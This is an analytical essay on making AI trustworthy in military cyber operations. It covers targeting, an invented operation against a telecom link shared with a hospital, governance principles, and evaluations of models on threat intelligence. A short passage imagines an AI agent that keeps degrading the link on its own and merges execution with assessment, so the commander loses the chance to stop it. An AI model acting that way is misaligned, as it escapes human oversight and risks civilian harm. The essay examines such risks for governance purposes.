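# Trustworthy AI in military cyber operations: intelligence, targeting and effects assessment

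## Military cyber operations and the work AI does in them

In a military cyber operation, armed forces use digital means to gather intelligence from, defend, disrupt or damage computer systems and what depends on them. These operations produce more data than any staff can read, much of it about machines the staff will never see. Armed forces now use AI to sort the data their sensors collect, to help choose targets and how to act against them, and to help assess what the action changed. A commander needs grounds for relying on AI, and those grounds differ between these tasks.

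Intelligence gathering in cyberspace means obtaining information from other people's systems, usually without their knowledge. *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), a US doctrine manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, separates the intelligence work of national agencies from military missions, though commanders can use the agencies' findings in their plans. The separation is less clear in practice, because a force that gains access to a network to collect information may later use the same access to disrupt it.

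Defence covers everything a force does to keep its own networks usable. US Cyber Command, the American headquarters for cyber operations, also sends teams to look for intruders on partner countries' networks. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) reports more than two dozen of these "hunt forward" missions in 2025. Rudd leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems.

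Offensive operations create effects on someone else's systems to achieve a military objective. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) defines degrading an asset as cutting its capacity or performance to a chosen level, disrupting it as stopping it completely for a set period, and destroying it as putting it beyond repair. Public examples rarely include details. Rudd told senators that his command had combined cyber effects and intelligence with the US military mission in Venezuela, but did not describe the effects.

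Planners divide cyberspace into three layers. The physical layer is hardware with a geographic location, such as servers, cables and routers (machines that direct traffic between networks). The logical layer is code and data, such as operating systems, protocols and applications. The cyber-persona layer sits above it and consists of the accounts, email addresses and aliases through which people appear online. A cyber operation always acts on the logical layer and may also affect the other two. Bombing a data centre affects cyberspace, but NATO does not count it as a cyber operation.

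### An invented operation

In this fictional case, two states are at war. The commander of one side's joint task force wants to keep the enemy's air-defence batteries from receiving timely orders while transport aircraft cross the region one night. The orders travel from a regional headquarters over a communications link on which the enemy's forces rent capacity from a civilian telecom provider. Two of the provider's routers carry both this link and a hospital's telephone lines, patient records and ambulance dispatch.

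The plan is to degrade the link to a tenth of its normal capacity for six hours and then let it recover. The scope of the commander's authorisation (the systems, actions and period it covers) is limited to slowing the military traffic on those two routers for those six hours. It does not cover traffic belonging to the hospital or the provider's other customers.

The staff's map of the provider's network is three weeks old. They do not know whether the hospital has a second connection, or whether the enemy can send its orders by radio once the link slows. Ten days before the planned night, an unidentified intruder broke into the task force's supply system from an address belonging to the provider. The staff already use AI to analyse intelligence, and they are considering whether to let an AI system degrade the link.

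### From objective to assessment

Armed forces select and act on targets through a fixed sequence called the joint targeting cycle ("joint" because land, sea, air and cyber staffs all take part). NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the cycle into six phases. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff lists the same six under nearly the same names.

| Phase | What the staff do | In the invented operation | Function |
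|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Turn political and military direction into aims that someone can observe and measure | Settle what "no timely orders" means and how to measure it | Groundwork for effects assessment |
| 2. Target development | Identify possible targets, verify their function, show how affecting them would serve the mission, check lawfulness | Find the routers that carry the link and learn what else they carry | Intelligence analysis |
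| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match targets with suitable means and look for unwanted effects | Compare slowing the link with other options; estimate the harm to the hospital | Intelligence analysis, preparing engagement |
| 4. Commander's decision | Set priorities, approve or cancel, assign forces | Approve the six-hour degradation, or refuse it | Target engagement |
| 5. Planning and execution | Plan in detail, act, monitor, redirect | Slow the link | Target engagement |
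| 6. Assessment | Judge what changed and whether to act again | Find out whether the batteries went without orders and whether the hospital suffered | Effects assessment |

Intelligence staff support every phase, but most of the facts that the other phases depend on enter in the second, so a mistake there can affect later phases. If the old map shows the hospital on a different router, the estimate of civilian harm in phase 3 will be too low, and the commander will rely on it when approving the operation. If the staff then use the same map to decide where to measure, the assessment may also miss the harm.

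NATO splits assessment into physical, functional and system questions. The telecom link has no physical damage. The functional question is how much traffic it still carries, and the system question is whether the enemy's air defence has become less effective. An operation can cut the link's traffic without weakening the air defence, for instance if the headquarters switches to radio within ten minutes.

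Tactical units run a shorter loop, often listed as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber component, said in August 2026 that AI agents now cut the time needed for reconnaissance and attack preparation from months or years to minutes and seconds, ExecutiveGov reported. He was describing what attackers can do to American networks and arguing for faster defences. AI shortens some steps of the cycle much more than others. An AI system may read a network map in seconds, but the commander still needs someone to find out whether the hospital has a second connection.

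### Why these operations are hard to judge

An account or network address does not identify a person, because one person can run several cyber-personas and several people can share one. States can also work through proxies or leave traces that point to somebody else. NATO therefore holds that attribution, the judgement of which person, group or state carried out an operation, should draw on several sources of intelligence and not on digital evidence alone. In the invented case, the staff can learn from the provider's address where the traffic last passed on its way to the supply system, but very little about who sent it.

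Soldiers and civilians also use the same equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that enemies, allies, neutral parties and other US government departments may all be using the same part of cyberspace at once, and that the Pentagon itself depends on commercial internet providers over which it has no direct authority. An effect on a single router can spread to many other places, intentionally or not. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, played down the danger of hitting civilian systems, saying that planners "know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". Planners usually know where hospitals are, but it is harder to know which router an ambulance dispatch system depends on.

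The network also changes. Providers reroute traffic, replace equipment and update software without telling anyone outside the company. NATO describes cyberspace as being in constant flux, and adds that preparation takes longer where the target is complex or where collateral damage and secrecy matter. The more time a staff spends on avoiding harm to the hospital, the older its picture of the network may be when the operation begins, unless it keeps that picture up to date.

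The effects of cyber operations are also hard to observe, since they can't be photographed from the air like a crater. NATO concedes that these effects may seem intangible to people not directly involved, which makes their military value harder to quantify. If the targeted link goes quiet, the operation may have worked, or the enemy may have switched to another channel or had no orders to send that night. Harm to civilians is no easier to see, because measurements of network traffic don't show whether an ambulance arrived late. NATO called methods for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations "nascent" in its targeting doctrine.

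In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, trace many of the legal worries about AI in offensive cyber operations to the deliberately abstract wording of the law of war, including its disputed definition of an attack, and to the features of cyberspace itself, both of which predate AI. AI's own weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to poor data and its opaque reasoning, also affect drone strikes. Pouw and Pijpers suspect that the combination of these problems still produces something new, but leave open exactly what. It is already fairly clear that a staff using AI can draw many more conclusions in an hour from the same doubtful data.

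### Recommending and acting

The harm a wrong conclusion does depends partly on what the software can do with it. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends and leaves the action to a person, while an AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The same model can serve in either role, depending on the tools and permissions people give it.

The NSA wants AI to provide decision support for intelligence analysts working through very large collections of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Also in intelligence work, the US Army's Task Force Lexington has 17 agent-based elements that scan the Pentagon's network every day, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*.

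For target engagement, Pouw and Pijpers describe decision-support tools that rank targets, simulate courses of action and combine data on how civilian and military systems depend on each other. With such a tool, the task force's staff could see that slowing the two routers would probably also slow the hospital's dispatch system. Pouw and Pijpers also describe software that explores a network and adjusts its behaviour with no human input, which makes it an agent in the full sense. The Army is seeking defensive agents through Project Griffin to detect and respond to hostile activity on its networks. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that its agents work on securing, defending and attacking networks, and that for now a human remains in the loop for all of this work.

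Effects assessment gets less attention. Rudd lists collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control as the areas where Cyber Command is using AI, but not assessment. In the invented operation, a decision-support system might compare traffic on the link before and during the six hours and give the commander an estimate of how far capacity fell. An agent might choose on its own which points to measure, keep measuring through the night, and slow the link again whenever it recovered. It would then be carrying out phases 5 and 6 at once, and the commander would lose the pause in which to look at the evidence and stop.

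### Current programmes, and what stays secret

In spring 2026 Rudd announced in an internal email that the NSA and Cyber Command would form a joint task force to speed up the use of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) on highly classified networks. The task force is to assess how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can run safely on "high-side" systems, those with the highest classification, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three people familiar with the effort. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. The immediate cause was new models that can find security flaws faster than the best human hackers, including Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released to a restricted group in April.

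A task force to study safe deployment is better evidence of plans to use AI than of actual use. Rudd went further in his statement to the Senate, describing a growing series of AI pilot projects and saying that many already had operational impact. According to Axios, 2026 is also the first year Cyber Command has had money set aside for AI, and it is spending some of it on infrastructure that lets operators switch between different companies' models.

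The NSA's experience with Mythos gives a practical reason to want that freedom. In June, some NSA staff lost access to Mythos 5 while others in the agency could still use it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By August, officials were telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that without Mythos the NSA would find it far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. They also said that tests were under way of whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. Whether the NSA has used it in a real offensive operation is unconfirmed, as Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) noted in June.

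Much else is secret. Politico's sources on the task force stayed anonymous because officials consider the programme highly sensitive, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive*. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, spoke about the agency's talks with AI companies but did not say which models it uses, Defense One (2026) reported. The American doctrine on cyber operations has a classified appendix on planning. Secrecy can also limit what allies know about each other's operations. NATO relies on offensive capabilities that member states volunteer and continue to control, and it acknowledges that its own staff may have limited insight into how a contributing state developed a target. The public record therefore consists largely of officials describing their own programmes. Neither Rudd's statement nor Novotny's interview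 contains an error rate or an account of a system that failed.

The record also comes mostly from the United States. Rudd told senators that both allies and adversaries are pursuing military AI, and that adversaries use it for much the same purposes as the United States does. He said China has a substantial cyber force backed by its own technology industry, and that Russia's military and intelligence cyber units serve the Kremlin's strategic aims in Ukraine. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is rapidly transforming cyber risk, in a statement that NSA (2026) published. Their warning concerns a threat and is not evidence of what any of the five armed forces has fielded.

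The most specific claim about rival states comes from testimony to the House Armed Services Committee by Sutton (2026), a US defence official. Sutton cited industry research showing that "threat actors" in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in cyber operations, and a Google report that such actors were using its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. "Threat actors" can include criminals and hired proxies as well as military units, and Sutton was urging Congress to support faster American adoption of AI. The testimony is decent evidence that hostile groups in those countries use AI, but only weak evidence of how their armed forces use it.

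## What makes a military cyber AI system trustworthy

Rudd and Novotny both speak confidently about their command's AI. Their confidence is a form of trust, which is an attitude. A system is trustworthy for a stated task if its properties justify relying on it for that task, and a user's attitude does not change those properties. People can also rely on a system they do not trust. A planner with ten minutes left, for example, may accept a tool's answer because there is no time to check it.

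Schlicker and Langer warn in *Towards Warranted Trust* (2021) that users overtrust poor systems and undertrust good ones. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from its perceived trustworthiness, which users infer from cues. In their account, the accuracy of that inference depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, whether the user notices them, and how the user weighs them.

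Suppose a decision-support tool uses a three-week-old map to draw a clean diagram of the telecom provider's network, with the hospital on its own router. The age of the map, unlike the neatness of the diagram, is a relevant cue to whether the tool can be trusted. But it only helps if the tool displays the date, and an analyst notices it and knows that three weeks is a long time for a commercial network.

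Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, add that the assessment depends on the user's own standards. A system may be 85 per cent accurate on a particular set of data, but whether that is high enough depends on who is using it and for what. In their medical example, a novice who would do worse alone might accept 85 per cent, while an expert might want 95. They also argue that one person's judgement informs another's. If an analyst tells the commander that the tool has worked well for a month, that opinion becomes one of the commander's cues, and perhaps the only one.

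Schlicker and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that users can make a system more trustworthy by lowering their standards. That may be sensible for someone who expected perfection, but it is less sensible in the invented operation, where the task force chooses the standard and the hospital's patients suffer much of the harm from a mistake. An armed force therefore needs standards that do not vary with what each commander will tolerate.

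### A framework for military cyber operations

Clara Maathuis, who works on AI and cyber security at the Open University in the Netherlands, proposes a definition and a framework in *Towards Trustworthy AI-based Military Cyber Operations* (2024). She defines trustworthy AI for military cyber operations as a sub-field of AI concerned with embedding legal, social and ethical norms, principles and values in the AI systems that armed forces build or use for these operations, from design to use. She knew of no earlier definition for the military cyber domain. Her framework has three dimensions: functions, phases and context.

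Maathuis uses "functions" to mean the norms a system has to comply with, rather than the tasks it performs. Legal norms include the law of war, rules of engagement, criminal law and domestic law. Social principles are the standards and guidelines published by bodies such as the European Commission, the engineers' association IEEE and defence organisations. Ethical values include transparency, responsibility, security, privacy, robustness, autonomy, fairness and non-maleficence (avoiding harm).

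In the design phase, the team defines the norms and plans for unintended effects. During development, it implements each value with a technique, such as an explanation method for transparency. During evaluation, it tests the system against the norms in realistic scenarios. Once the system is in use, the team monitors it and collects feedback, including on harm to bystanders.

Context covers the operation, its stakeholders and the dynamics between them. Stakeholders include commanders and engineers, as well as the civilians and neutral parties whom the operation affects. Dynamics are the relationships between stakeholders, such as dependence, information flows and conflicts of interest.

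Maathuis illustrates the framework with malware that degrades an enemy's communication lines in wartime, an example close to the invented operation. A team applying the framework to the telecom link would have to consider the hospital's patients during design, because they are stakeholders, and again in every later phase. Those patients are easy to leave out when a team thinks only about the enemy's air defence.

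The same team could not use the framework to determine when its system is good enough. Robustness, for instance, covers a system's ability to perform as intended when its data or surroundings change, but Maathuis gives no figure for how far performance may fall. Her definition of trustworthy AI can't be used to judge a system either, because it describes a field of work. Two years earlier, in *On the Road to Designing Responsible AI Systems in Military Cyber Operations*, she had defined "responsible AI" in almost the same words, so the switch to "trustworthy" adds little.

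Maathuis does not rank the values either, and they can conflict. To find out whether ambulance dispatch depends on a router, the staff may have to examine traffic about patients, so avoiding harm can mean intruding on their privacy. A full log of what an AI agent did makes its actions more transparent, but the log would also be valuable to an enemy who stole it. Maathuis mentions one conflict, between explainability and accuracy, and leaves developers to settle it.

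Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications and concluded that evaluators can use established metrics for technical requirements such as robustness. Human-centred requirements such as fairness often need more nuanced assessment that considers ethics, law and culture. Maathuis could not be expected to set a numerical threshold for human dignity. The lack of one for robustness is harder to excuse, although she leaves applying her framework to later research.

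### Three official lists

Much of what Maathuis calls social principles comes from lists drawn up by official bodies. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. The US Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, as Lopez reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). NATO's defence ministers agreed six "principles of responsible use" in October 2021.

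| Concern | Commission's expert group (2019) | US Defense Department (2020) | NATO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in charge and answer for results | Human agency and oversight; accountability | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability |
| The system works as intended | Technical robustness and safety | Reliable | Reliability |
| People can understand and check it | Transparency | Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
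| People can stop it | Part of human oversight | Governable | Governability |
| It does not treat groups unfairly | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equitable | Bias mitigation |
| It complies with the law | No separate item | No separate item | Lawfulness |
| It protects personal data | Privacy and data governance | No item | No item |
| It benefits society at large | Societal and environmental well-being | No item | No item |

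The lists largely overlap. Both military lists have a separate entry for the ability to switch a system off, which makes sense for software that may act inside someone else's network. Only the European list has an entry for privacy, which matters to the hospital's patients because their records cross the targeted routers. A planner using either military list could raise the patients' privacy only under the general duty to obey the law.

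The Defense Department's definition of "reliable" goes further than Maathuis's account of robustness by calling for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. It still does not specify how often a reliable system may be wrong.

### Which military principles still apply in 2026

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, does not mention or repeal the five principles. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it in January, uses "responsible AI" to mean models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services and told the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

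The "blockers" that Hegseth lists for removal are in data sharing, security authorisations, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. Defense One (2026) also counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among them, but Hegseth redefines responsible AI in a separate passage. For reliability, the inclusion of testing in the list probably matters more than the new definition. Hegseth also ordered a monthly board with the power to waive requirements that have no basis in statute, which could include the five principles because they are only departmental policy. Maathuis does not rank the danger of moving too slowly against "the risks of imperfect alignment", but Hegseth does, and in his view moving too slowly is the greater danger.

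The principles appear to survive on paper. The department's chief information officer still has the 2020 announcement online, and an undated Department of the Air Force page lists a 2021 memo on implementing responsible AI. This is weak evidence, since web pages often outlast the policies they describe. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is better evidence, at least for the principle of responsibility, because commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for meeting its obligations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both congressional armed services committees, in their versions of the 2026 defence authorisation act, told the Secretary to develop AI governance frameworks and set up teams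 to oversee and assess models.

The five principles are probably still formally in place, since no public repeal has surfaced, but an official who wants to skip a test probably has more room to do so than in 2020. NATO recommitted to its six principles in a revised AI strategy in July 2024, though that is rather old evidence of their standing today. In offensive cyber operations, member states control the capabilities they lend, so the effect of NATO's principles depends largely on how seriously the contributing state takes them.

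### One list for every system

A shared list may also cover too many different kinds of system to be useful. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine military systems from radio translation to drone swarms and argue that criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. For example, face recognition raises worries about false matches and ethnic bias, while a tool that translates intercepted speech is more likely to mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one.

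Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. An intelligence system takes over analytical work but need not replace human judgement on the gravest decisions. With a system that recommends targets, people may be tempted to hand over the decision itself, or to accept a recommendation because of how the screen presents it. Wood and colleagues want researchers and policy-makers to name the exact system and its use, and warn that rules for "AI" in general could be unworkable.

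Supporters of common principles value the breadth that Wood and colleagues object to. The American principles of 2020 were meant to guide both combat and non-combat uses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. In 2023 the United States promoted a political declaration on military AI that covers weapons, decision support and payroll software. Sasha Baker, then a senior Pentagon policy official, said the declaration offered states "a basis for building common understanding", in a statement that the 315th Airlift Wing posted. Allies who plan an operation together need some shared vocabulary. Common principles also apply to new uses that do not yet have rules, such as when a staff turns a decision-support model into an agent.

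Wood and colleagues help to reconcile these positions in a footnote, where they observe that an intelligence system and a targeting system can make exactly the same mistake, and that the difference lies in the significance of the output. If a tool puts the hospital on the wrong router, the error is the same whether the staff wanted a map or a target, but they can tolerate fewer such errors when they want a target. A staff can therefore use a common principle to decide what to ask about every system, but each use needs its own answer. That answer also has to cover the circumstances of use, which Wood and colleagues think usually matter more than the system itself but leave out for reasons of length.

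### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some scholars object to calling software "trustworthy". Trust between people depends on goodwill and honesty. Software cannot act on moral grounds, so on this view it can be reliable but not trustworthy. In an armed force, calling a tool trustworthy also makes it easier to blame the tool for harm, such as a delayed ambulance, and harder to ask who chose to rely on it.

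One reply is that people treat machines as trustworthy anyway, and researchers need a word for whether they are right to. "Reliable" is also too narrow. People usually trust a person on the grounds of ability, benevolence and integrity. Schlicker and colleagues describe how research on automation translates these into performance, purpose and process. An agent could slow the telecom link to a tenth of its capacity every time and keep no record of which other traffic it had touched. It would be reliable, but the commander could not check whether it had stayed within its scope. If trustworthiness means the properties that justify reliance for a stated task, calling a machine trustworthy makes no claim about its character. The worry about blame remains, and a good requirement addresses it by naming who is responsible.

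### From a principle to a requirement

A principle becomes testable once someone has stated the task, the conditions in which the system will do it, how much error its users can tolerate, the evidence that the error stays within that limit, and who is accountable for relying on the system.

In the invented operation, the staff want a decision-support tool to identify which routers also carry essential civilian traffic. For this task, "reliable" might mean meeting the following requirement. The figures are also invented.

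| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | For each router the staff are considering, answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the question whether it carries traffic for a hospital, an emergency service or a utility |
| Conditions | Commercial telecom networks, with network data no more than seven days old; with older data the tool must answer "unknown" |
| Tolerable error | The tool answers "no" for fewer than 2 per cent of the routers that do carry such traffic, and fails to clear at most 20 per cent of those that do not |
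| Evidence | No wrong "no" in a test on 149 routers that carry such traffic, from many different providers; a separate test on routers that carry none; both repeated for every new version of the tool |
| Person who answers | The head of the target-development team confirms that the conditions hold on the night; the commander answers for the decision to rely on the tool |

If the tool wrongly cleared 2 per cent of the routers that matter, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a mistake would be 0.98 to the power of *n*, which drops below 5 per cent at 149 cases. A clean run of 149 cases therefore lets the testers reject an error rate of 2 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 1 per cent would require 299 clean cases. If the testers decide in advance to allow one mistake, the 2 per cent limit requires 236 cases.

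The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If all 149 routers belong to one company with one set of faulty records, they amount to far fewer than 149 independent cases. The testers also need to know what each router really carries, which probably means working with friendly providers who share their internal records. The enemy's provider may build its network differently, and testing more friendly routers would not remove that doubt.

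A supplier's figures about training data cannot replace such a test. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which they calculate is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. Neither figure measures how often the missile picks the wrong target.

The error limits differ because the mistakes have different consequences. A wrong "no" could slow ambulance dispatch for six hours, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. Setting the limits at 2 and 20 per cent is a value judgement about which mistake is worse, and somebody with authority has to make it. The limit on false alarms also stops a tool from passing by flagging every router. If the tool reports confidence levels, the staff need a separate requirement for calibration, which is how closely those levels match how often the tool is right.

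"Governable" fits the same five parts quite well, since testers can measure how often and how quickly a stop command works. "Equitable" fits less easily, because people first have to agree on what counts as unfair.

In the invented operation, the staff's map is three weeks old, so under the requirement the tool must return "unknown" for both routers, however well it did in testing. The head of the team can get newer data or find out about the hospital's connections some other way.

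The requirement would also be hard to reconcile with current American policy. The Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. A test result applies only to the version tested, so testers would have to rerun all their cases within that month, or staff would be relying on a model that nobody had tested for the job.

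## Intelligence analysis from incomplete and deceptive data

The staff in the invented operation need their analysts to tell them what the two routers currently carry, which machines the intruder reached in the break-in to the supply system, and what happened there. The analysts have to work this out from network data that was collected for another purpose or that the enemy had a chance to tamper with.

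Sensors record activity on a network, and detection software picks out the records that look suspicious. An analyst or a model then extracts facts from those records, such as addresses, file names and times, and summarizes them. Finally, an analyst writes a report for the commander on what probably happened and how sure the analyst is.

Each step works only on what the previous one passed on. If no sensor covered the supply system's backup server, the detection software can't flag an intrusion there, and the summary will read exactly as it would if the server were untouched. Small losses also compound. If each of the four steps before the report keeps 90 per cent of what matters, and the losses are independent, the analyst receives about 66 per cent (0.9 to the power of 4). False items are passed on too, and they get harder to spot at each step. A wrong address in a log can be compared with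 the raw record beside it, but a summary repeats the address in a fluent sentence without that record.

### The Army's tools

US Army Cyber Command has software for most of this work. Its Gabriel Nimbus platform holds the Army's data for defending its networks, monitoring users and hunting intruders. Two newer tools run on it. NimbusAI automates analysts' workflows, and GuardianGPT lets soldiers query the data in ordinary language. Together they turn raw network data into briefings for commanders, according to *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from the command's own news service.

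Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, told Garrett that NimbusAI moves a soldier's attention from digging through data to assessing "an already-identified threat". That saves a lot of time when the identification is right. It also means the soldier may never look at the records the software did not flag. Garrett gives no accuracy figures for either tool.

Panoptic Junction belongs to the detection step. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* describes two stages. The tool first combines threat intelligence with data from the platform on which the Pentagon authorises its IT systems, and identifies the risks that matter most for a given part of the network. A second set of AI functions uses those priorities to search the event logs for anomalies. This concentrates the search where an attack is most likely to succeed, but it also makes detection depend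 on how complete the authorisation records are. If they leave out a server installed last month, the tool may give it too little attention.

Collection involves similar choices. CyberScoop reported that Morgan Adamski, speaking as executive director of Cyber Command, described a monitoring tool placed at selected choke points in the Pentagon's network and loaded with indicators already linked to known adversaries. She said it had found malicious activity nobody had seen before. The tool still can't observe traffic that never passes a choke point.

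### What a detection rate leaves out

The one performance figure the Army publishes for Panoptic Junction is the prototype's 87 per cent success rate in detecting malicious activity (Roman, 2025, *Forging the Future*). In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90 per cent, in remarks that The Vanguard USA took from National Defense magazine.

A detection rate is the share of malicious events that a system flags, and a false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. The Army has not given a false-alarm rate. For an analyst reviewing alerts, that rate usually matters more than the detection rate because almost all events on a network are harmless.

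A hypothetical network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, which is the share of events that are malicious, is 0.01 per cent. The table shows how the network's alerts change under different assumptions.

| Case | Malicious events | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
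| Perfect detection | 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Fewer false alarms | 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Test data that are half malicious | 500,000 | 90% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alerts that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is far larger than the first. Perfect detection therefore barely helps in the table, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its original value raises the share from under 1 per cent to about 47 per cent. Test results can mislead because developers often need many attacks in their test data to have anything to measure, and at that higher base rate, shown in the last row, the same tool looks nearly flawless.

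At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 840 hours to review the alerts in the starting case and about 16 hours in the case with fewer false alarms. A million events is also a modest number. The Pentagon's network has more than three million users on any given day, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom seeing successes with Panoptic Junction artificial intelligence capability*, and each produces many events.

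In practice, a defence team considers related alerts together. One intrusion tends to set off several alerts, and software can group them. A team can also run a second check on everything the first one flagged. If the second check has the same rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent, 81 true and about 100 false alerts remain, so 45 per cent are right. Independence is hard to achieve because two checks that use the same incomplete log will often make the same mistake.

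Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that the prototype's missed detections were "either unsuccessful attacks or behaviors that could be categorized as benign". This is reassuring, but it makes the 87 per cent detection rate harder to interpret. If the test labelled benign behaviour as malicious, the real detection rate may have been higher. But an unsuccessful attack is still evidence that somebody tried, and an intelligence analyst would want to know about it.

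Barrett also listed fewer false positives among the aims of the year-long pilot, so the prototype probably produced enough of them to bother its users. Nothing published shows whether the 87 and 90 per cent figures come from comparable tests, so they are weak evidence that the tool improved. Roman also reports that Army analysts used AI to uncover hidden enemy infrastructure in minutes, where older methods would have taken days. The result is impressive, but one success gives little indication of how often the method fails.

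### Extracting facts from evidence

Once an alert has shown the analyst where to look, the next step is to extract indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a network address or a file's digital fingerprint that other defenders can search for. An attacker's address and a victim's address have the same form, so extraction software has to use context to tell them apart. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) note in *A SoK for SoCs* that existing extraction systems may list the fingerprint of PowerShell, a standard Windows administration tool, as an indicator because an attacker misused it. Defenders who searched for that indicator would find it on ordinary machines.

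The provider's address in the invented supply-system logs raises the same difficulty. It could belong to a server the intruder rented, or to another customer of the provider whose system the intruder had also broken into. If a tool labels the address "enemy infrastructure", that label is a judgement, even though applying it looks like clerical work.

Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations about how they turn raw evidence into intelligence that others can use. Fifteen used scripts, 13 worked by hand and three used language models. Fifteen saw filtering noisy logs as a promising use of AI, yet 16 questioned whether AI could do it reliably.

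To test this, the team ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and replayed five real intrusions on a small controlled network. Two analysts independently decided which pieces of evidence mattered, then discussed their disagreements. The team gave the evidence to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, so an organisation can run it on its own hardware without sending secret data to a supplier.

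This is one of the few tests of recent models on raw evidence. The models separated malicious indicators from harmless noise better than fixed rules did, and they identified attack techniques that the rules missed. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators that analysts had labelled, and they did not reliably base their claims on the evidence provided. They were better at converting an analyst's finished findings into STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, and every model preserved the findings it received.

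Such tests are rare. Vasan and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found only 16 on producing intelligence from an organisation's own evidence. Most of what researchers know about language models in this field comes from the easier task of reading other analysts' finished reports.

### Reading finished reports

The best-known sceptical result comes from Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Earlier studies had found high accuracy on single sentences or short paragraphs. Mezzi and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extract four kinds of fact from each of 350 real reports, which averaged 3,009 words.

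They measured precision, the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model found. The ranges below cover the three models when given instructions but no worked examples.

| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the hacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Software vulnerabilities the group exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
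| Method of attack | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

In the vulnerability row, roughly three in ten of the extracted items were wrong and about one in ten of the real ones was missing. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up the facts they needed with related ones, because a report on one campaign often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other methods that the same group used before.

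Adding worked examples to the prompt, or training the models further on similar reports, gave mixed results, though the paper describes both more negatively than its results justify. Further training lowered GPT-4o's score for group names from 0.87 to 0.68, but raised Gemini's precision on methods of attack from 0.68 to 0.89. Worked examples improved the balance of precision and recall on vulnerabilities for all three models.

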